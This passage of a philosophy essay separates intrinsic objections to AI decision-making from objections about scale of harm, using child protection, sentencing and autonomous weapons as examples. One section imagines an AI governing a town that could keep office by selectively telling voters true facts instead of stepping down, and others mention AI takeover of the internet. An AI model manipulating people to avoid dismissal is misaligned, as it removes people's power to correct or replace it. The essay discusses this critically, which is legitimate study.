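For this worry, the answer to the perfect-performance question is yes, at least if a machine's task is to serve its owner. If its task were to protect everyone's influence, people losing influence would mean it had failed. The answer to the small-harm question depends on what people fear about losing influence. Those who fear poverty or mistreatment would stop worrying if the worst outcome were mild, so their objection is about scale and resembles the fear of concentrated power. But some people would object even to a comfortable life in which they had no say. According to Mills, Elon Musk has predicted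 that people will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Someone who would hate that life even if they were well cared for answers yes to both questions.

Even that person may see nothing wrong with a particular machine decision. One council that lets AI plan its bus routes has hardly disempowered anybody. They object to a condition of society, so this concern doesn't fit neatly into either of the two main kinds of objection.

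Reserving a short list of decisions for people would do little to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, because people could still lose it through everything left off the list. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics. For example, a government might track how much of its revenue comes from taxes on wages and treat a steep fall as a warning. Alignment researchers would need to study both whether each system obeys and what happens when millions of obedient systems serve competing owners.

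### A good ruler nobody chose

Political philosophers have a more direct objection to government by AI. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replies to people who claim the right to rule because they know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what you should eat but have no right to make you eat it. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies this reasoning to algorithms, arguing that government by systems people can't understand or take part in may be illegitimate even if it gets good results.

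Suppose an AI manages parks and rubbish collection for a town of 2,000 people better than any council has. It is honest and it listens, but nobody elected it and nobody can dismiss it. The objection that it has no right to govern is intrinsic, because it would remain even if the AI never made a mistake, and even though the worst the AI could do is leave rubbish uncollected.

The objection that an AI lacks democratic authority is easier to satisfy than most intrinsic objections. If the residents voted to appoint the AI and could vote it out, much of the complaint would go away. A vote wouldn't answer the objection that a machine's verdict on a burglar can't express blame. Philosophers such as Richard Arneson see little to complain about in the first place, because they hold that the right to rule depends on results. On that view, an AI that governs better than a parliament has a better claim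 to rule. But few people would accept rule by a foreign country just because it ran public services better.

An objector of this kind would ask alignment researchers for a system that leaves office when voters dismiss it and doesn't influence them to keep it. The second requirement is harder than it sounds, because a system that talks to every resident every day could win elections without lying, just by choosing which true things to mention.

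### A system that makes fewer errors without an override

The objections lead to different advice when human control itself does harm. Suppose an AI system decides which children to remove from home in an emergency. It handles 200,000 reports a year and gets 1% of them, or 2,000, gravely wrong, either leaving a child in danger or taking one from a safe home. Suppose also that social workers can overrule the system, and that they correct 400 of these errors but overturn 0.5% of the 198,000 correct decisions. That adds 990 grave errors, so the total rises to 2,590. Human reviewers fail often enough in practice to make this plausible.

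Figures for a normal year leave out rare disasters. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that a faulty update makes the system misread a common type of injury. The fault causes 30,000 extra grave errors over the year if nobody can overrule the system, but only 2,000 if social workers can, because they notice the fault sooner.

Alternatively, social workers could have no override in individual cases, while an independent team checks 50 random decisions a day and can suspend the system. The team would normally find a grave error every other day. With the fault, it would find about eight a day, so it should be able to stop the system within a week, after roughly 600 extra errors.

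| Arrangement | Grave errors in a normal year | Average added by the rare fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override and no checks | 2,000 | 600 | 2,600 |
| Social workers can overrule each decision | 2,590 | 40 | 2,630 |
| No override, but daily checks and an off switch | 2,000 | 12 | 2,012 |

Someone who cares only about total harm should recommend the daily checks. If those were impossible, the choice would depend on the chance of the fault, because the override does less harm only if that chance is above about 2.1% a year. Being 95% confident that the chance is lower would take around 140 years without a fault. Keeping the override would therefore be reasonable, especially if 30,000 errors in one year would overwhelm the courts that could correct them.

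The fear of misuse is another reason to keep social workers in these decisions. A government could use the system to take children from its opponents, and social workers who can refuse to take part are an obstacle to that, while an audit team appointed by the same government may not be.

An intrinsic objector shouldn't be satisfied with any of the three arrangements, since most families would still lose or keep a child because of a judgement that no person made. This objector should recommend that a social worker visit the home, listen to the parents and child, and decide, using the machine's assessment as one piece of evidence. Suppose that led to 3,500 grave errors in a normal year. Following the principle would then mean 1,500 more errors than the machine makes alone, and many of the victims would be children left with someone who hurts them. An absolutist would accept those extra errors,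 but it is hard to see why anyone with a defeasible objection should.

People who think AI decisions are wrong in themselves might agree to let the machine act for one night. It could move a child to safety at once, and a social worker would have to make a fresh decision the next day. Someone worried about total harm could also support this, because a wrongful removal would usually last a day instead of months. The one-night limit wouldn't help a child whom the machine wrongly left at home, so the social worker would have to review those cases too.

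Both objectors could also fund research into why a model reaches its conclusions. The audit team could use this research to find a shared fault, and a social worker could use it to decide whether to agree with the system. Both objectors should want to keep enough trained social workers, since people would have to handle about 550 urgent reports a day if the system were suspended. But after many years of good evidence that the system was safe, someone who feared only disasters could reasonably agree to employ fewer social workers.

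## How arguments fail when the objections are merged

The people who disagreed about the child-protection system could still agree on a one-night removal, because each knew what they were objecting to. People who confuse the two objections often defend one with evidence for the other, or think they have answered both after answering only one.

### Using mistakes to defend a principle

Suppose someone thinks that no machine should sentence people, however accurate it is, and argues like this:

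1. Sentencing software often overstates the risk that a defendant will reoffend.
2. So it is wrong in itself for a machine to sentence people. *(faulty step)*

A program's mistakes are a good reason not to use it, but they don't show that using any machine, even a perfect one, would be wrong. If better software appears a few years later and makes fewer mistakes than judges, the objection that machine decisions are wrong in themselves still stands, because it never depended on mistakes. But an objector who has spent years citing mistakes will find that hard to explain to someone who thinks the better software has answered the objection. This is partly why Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners against autonomous weapons to put dignity first.

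Mistakes can also be relevant to a principle. Asaro thinks that only someone who understands death should decide who dies, and a robot that shot a child holding a toy gun would seem not to understand what it was doing. But anyone who treats such mistakes as evidence that machines lack understanding must also treat a long record without them as some evidence that machines have it.

### Treating a large number as a different kind of wrong

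1. One formula determines whether thousands of prisoners can ask for parole.
2. So this is not the kind of decision a machine should make. *(faulty step)*

The number of people affected helps show how much harm a bad formula could do, but not whether a machine may decide, since that question already arises with one prisoner. Tax authorities use software to calculate millions of people's bills, and hardly anyone thinks a person should do the sums. It is also a mistake to defend a pilot scheme for machine sentencing by saying that it involves only twelve defendants, because if machine sentencing is wrong in itself, the scheme wrongs all twelve.

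A harmless act can become wrong when it is repeated widely. Creel and Hellman argue that this happens when every employer repeats the same arbitrary rejection of an applicant. Their objection is still about scale, because it no longer holds if the applicant has other places to apply. It would apply equally to human recruiters who shared a blacklist.

### Changing objections halfway through

1. A machine shouldn't choose who gets a liver, because nobody would answer for the choice.
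2. Even if a committee answered for it, a flaw in the score could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.
3. So the objection that nobody would answer for the choice still stands. *(faulty step)*

A critic can reasonably hold both objections, and raise one after losing an argument about the other, as long as they admit the loss. Otherwise, if the health service then tests the score thoroughly, the critic can go back to accountability, and the argument never ends. Supporters of machines may do the same thing when they praise a system's accuracy and then, after an audit finds it less accurate than doctors, say that it is at least faster without admitting they were wrong about accuracy.

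Before answering an objection, it helps to ask critics whether a good answer would lead them to drop it. Some may find that it wouldn't. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who treated AI as a moral issue typically gave practical reasons for opposing it, and refuting those reasons is unlikely to change a view that doesn't rest on them.

### Replying to the wrong objection

1. Autonomous weapons would save lives.
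2. So it isn't wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. *(faulty step)*

Saving lives might outweigh a wrong, but it doesn't show that there was no wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a duty that gives way to something more important still has some force, so whoever breaks it may owe an apology or compensation. For example, a doctor who breaks a promise to one patient in order to save another still owes the first an apology. A supporter of the weapons therefore has to argue either that the dignity argument fails or that the lives matter more.

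People who fear a catastrophe often get a reply that would suit someone else:

1. Everyone whom the software assesses gets an explanation and can appeal.
2. So a fault in the software can't do very great harm. *(faulty step)*

Appeals deal with one case at a time, usually after the harm has begun. A parole board can't quickly rehear thousands of cases, and nobody can appeal against a nuclear launch. Explanations of individual decisions might help an investigator find a fault that affects many of them, but only if somebody collects and compares the explanations. Adding a reviewer who approves hundreds of files a day doesn't answer the objection that AI decisions are wrong in themselves or the objection that they are dangerous at scale.

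### Agreeing on a rule but not on when to lift it

1. Some people want a person to approve every strike because a machine should never choose who dies.
2. Others want this because today's machines are unreliable.
3. So they all want the same rule. *(faulty step)*

Both objections support the same rule for now. In February 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was pressing Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of its models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, which he called "incompatible with democratic values". He also refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, mainly because AI is "simply not reliable enough" yet. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

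Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted the statement on a forum, where a commenter called quinn described the refusal on weapons as "not wrong but early" and worried that some of Anthropic's employees and supporters hadn't noticed. Jacobine objected instead that autonomous weapons would let a dictator do without soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. Better weapons would remove Amodei's main objection, probably strengthen Jacobine's, and make no difference to someone who accepts the dignity argument, even though all three could have signed the same petition in February.

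Quinn attributed the refusal on surveillance to moral conviction, but it seems to come at least partly from a fear about power. In explaining it, Amodei stresses that AI can assemble a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He would presumably worry much less about one detective using AI to read one suspect's records.

People who support a rule for different reasons can avoid an unexpected disagreement later by saying at the start what evidence, if any, would lead them to lift it.

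### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, while those in AI safety mostly try to prevent disasters involving more capable systems. The two fields mainly disagree about whether present or future harms deserve more attention. This does not match the distinction between intrinsic and scale-of-harm objections, since both kinds can concern present or future harms, and many objections in AI ethics are to biased software, which makes them performance objections.

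| | AI in use today | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic objection | A person should decide whether a prisoner has reformed | An AI has no right to govern a town that didn't choose it |
| Scale-of-harm objection | One faulty score affects tens of millions of patients | AI agents take over the internet |

Even "near-term" and "long-term" are ambiguous. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels combine four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The same case can be near-term on one question and long-term on another, since software in use today might entrench inequality for generations. The last question resembles the objection about scale of harm, but none of the four resembles the objection that AI decisions are wrong in themselves.

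Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of how the labels mislead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts didn't expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon. The label "long-term" also fits these dangers poorly now that Amodei fears a takeover of the internet within a year.

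In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest that both sides use a risk matrix, a chart companies use to plot how likely each risk is and how bad it would be. They tentatively rate human extinction as low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. In principle, a government can deal with both kinds of AI risk, just as a chemical company can guard against spills while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business.

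This is sensible advice about harms, but an intrinsic objection can't be plotted on the chart. If machine sentencing is wrong in itself, the wrong occurs every time a machine passes sentence, whatever happens afterwards.

Sætra and Danaher also distinguish the size of a risk from the politics of discussing it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by leading scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics replied that the risk was speculative, while others said that talking about it diverted attention from real harms or helped companies avoid regulation. The second complaint could be true even if the risk is real, so evidence about the risk can't settle it.

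Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) continue the quarrel in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They criticise the attention given to superintelligence, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. But open hostility is rare in research papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how each one treated the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, 59 papers as attempts at bridging, and only 32 as confrontational. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which seems unfair to many of these papers, since someone who writes about bias in loan software may have no reason to mention extinction.

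### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

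Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read about existential threats and people who read nothing.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
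|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some results were likely to look significant by chance. After correcting for this, they found that only the two figures for existential harm and the +0.18 were clearly different from zero, though the −0.42 came very close. In June, participants in every group also thought immediate harms were likelier than existential ones.

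The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about discrimination or job losses. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of danger highly, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. The experiments also measured reactions immediately after reading, not the effect of years of coverage.

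Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who worry about extinction, argue that warnings about it haven't produced a lasting public movement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign focused on these subjects might win more support for regulation, but its new supporters could lose interest once governments had protected their jobs.

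### Coalitions with separate reasons

People with different objections can still campaign together honestly. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on why. The paper suggests this approach for several subjects, including military AI.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a proposal in November 2026 that would suit such a coalition. He wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and also systems that people can't adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). People who accept the dignity argument have most reason to support the first ban, while those who fear an accidental war have most reason to support the second. If engineers made a weapon fully predictable, the second ban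 would no longer cover it, but the first still would if the weapon targeted people. Supporters of a treaty with both bans therefore wouldn't have to agree in advance about what should happen when the technology improves.

Stix and Maas admit that these agreements are brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. They can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and commits nobody to anything. Some critics of talk about extinction regard the people who warn of it as powerful latecomers with a sinister agenda. Sætra and Danaher think an alliance of convenience with these critics is possible, though the chance may be slim.

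### A constraint that gives way at 1,000 lives

One person can also combine the objections, if the intrinsic one can be outweighed. Recent philosophical work on delegating harmful acts to AI offers intrinsic reasons that can be. One is that whoever decides to harm someone should be able to recognise what is morally at stake and want to get it right. Few people would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even one whose verdicts had all been correct. Fear of what the psychopath would do next is a concern about performance, and it probably explains part of their reluctance but may not explain all of it. Another reason is that it is better, other things being equal, if someone can answer for a wrongful death. Other things are seldom equal, though, and it would be perverse to accept many more deaths just to have someone to blame for them.

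Suppose a general thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, unless following this rule would lead to more than 1,000 deaths. Autonomous weapons would save 1,200 more civilians over the coming year than weapons that require a person's approval. The exception therefore applies, and the general should use the autonomous weapons.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the autonomous weapons will start a wider war by mistake and kill 50,000 people. That is 500 deaths on average, which reduces the expected saving to 700 lives. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would still use the weapons, but the general shouldn't, because 700 is less than 1,000. The principle and the danger together rule out the weapons, though neither would have been enough alone.

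| Lives needed to override the rule | Weapons save 1,200, with no risk of a wider war | Weapons save 700 on average, after allowing for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (no rule) | Use them | Use them |
| More than 500 | Use them | Use them |
| More than 1,000 | Use them | Don't use them |
| More than 1,500 | Don't use them | Don't use them |
| No number is enough | Don't use them | Don't use them |

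The risk of a wider war changes the answer only for people whose threshold is between 700 and 1,200.

The general also has to decide whether saving 1,000 lives is meant to justify using the weapons for one year or for two. The weapons would save an average of 1,400 people over two years, so a rule that holds for each year separately would no longer hold if the general planned for both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a similar puzzle about two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop a skier is to shoot, and either skier might be acting innocently. The risk of killing an innocent person might be acceptable for each shot but too high for the two combined.

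One solution is to set the threshold for each killing. If the weapons would choose 200 victims a year and had to save five lives for each victim, they would have to save 1,000 people in one year or 2,000 in two, so the length of the period wouldn't affect whether their use was justified. But if they had to save 1,000 lives for each victim, they would have to save 200,000 people a year, and there would hardly ever be an exception to the rule.

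Thresholds also have odd effects when the number of people saved is close to the threshold. If the weapons would save exactly 1,000 people, the general could make it permissible to use them by putting one more person in danger for the weapons to save. Defenders of thresholds can reply that nobody knows such numbers precisely enough to try this, but that doesn't explain why doing it would be wrong.

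### Being unsure which moral view is right

Someone who doubts the dignity argument might still give it some weight. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) examines the theory that people should handle moral uncertainty as they would factual uncertainty, by multiplying how much is at stake on each moral view by the probability that the view is true.

Suppose a second general thinks the dignity argument has a 20% chance of being right, and that if it is right, using the weapons for a year would be as bad as 1,000 deaths. The possible wrong then counts as 200 deaths, so the general should use weapons that save an average of 700 people, but not ones that save 150. A general who was 80% sure of the argument would count the wrong as 800 deaths and refuse both.

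It is hard to say where the figure of 1,000 comes from, because people who think only results matter and people who believe in dignity have no agreed unit for comparing wrongs with deaths. Baker is concerned with another problem, called fanaticism, in which a very unlikely view dominates the decision because the stakes would be so high if it were true. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the year's use was as bad as ten million deaths would count as 10,000 deaths. A tiny chance of human extinction can dominate in the same way, so the problem affects both objections.

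Even with rough numbers, the method shows which estimates new evidence should change. If tests found that the chance of starting a wider war was 0.1% instead of 1%, the second general should lower the expected deaths in that war from 500 to 50, but should still give the dignity argument a 20% chance of being right.
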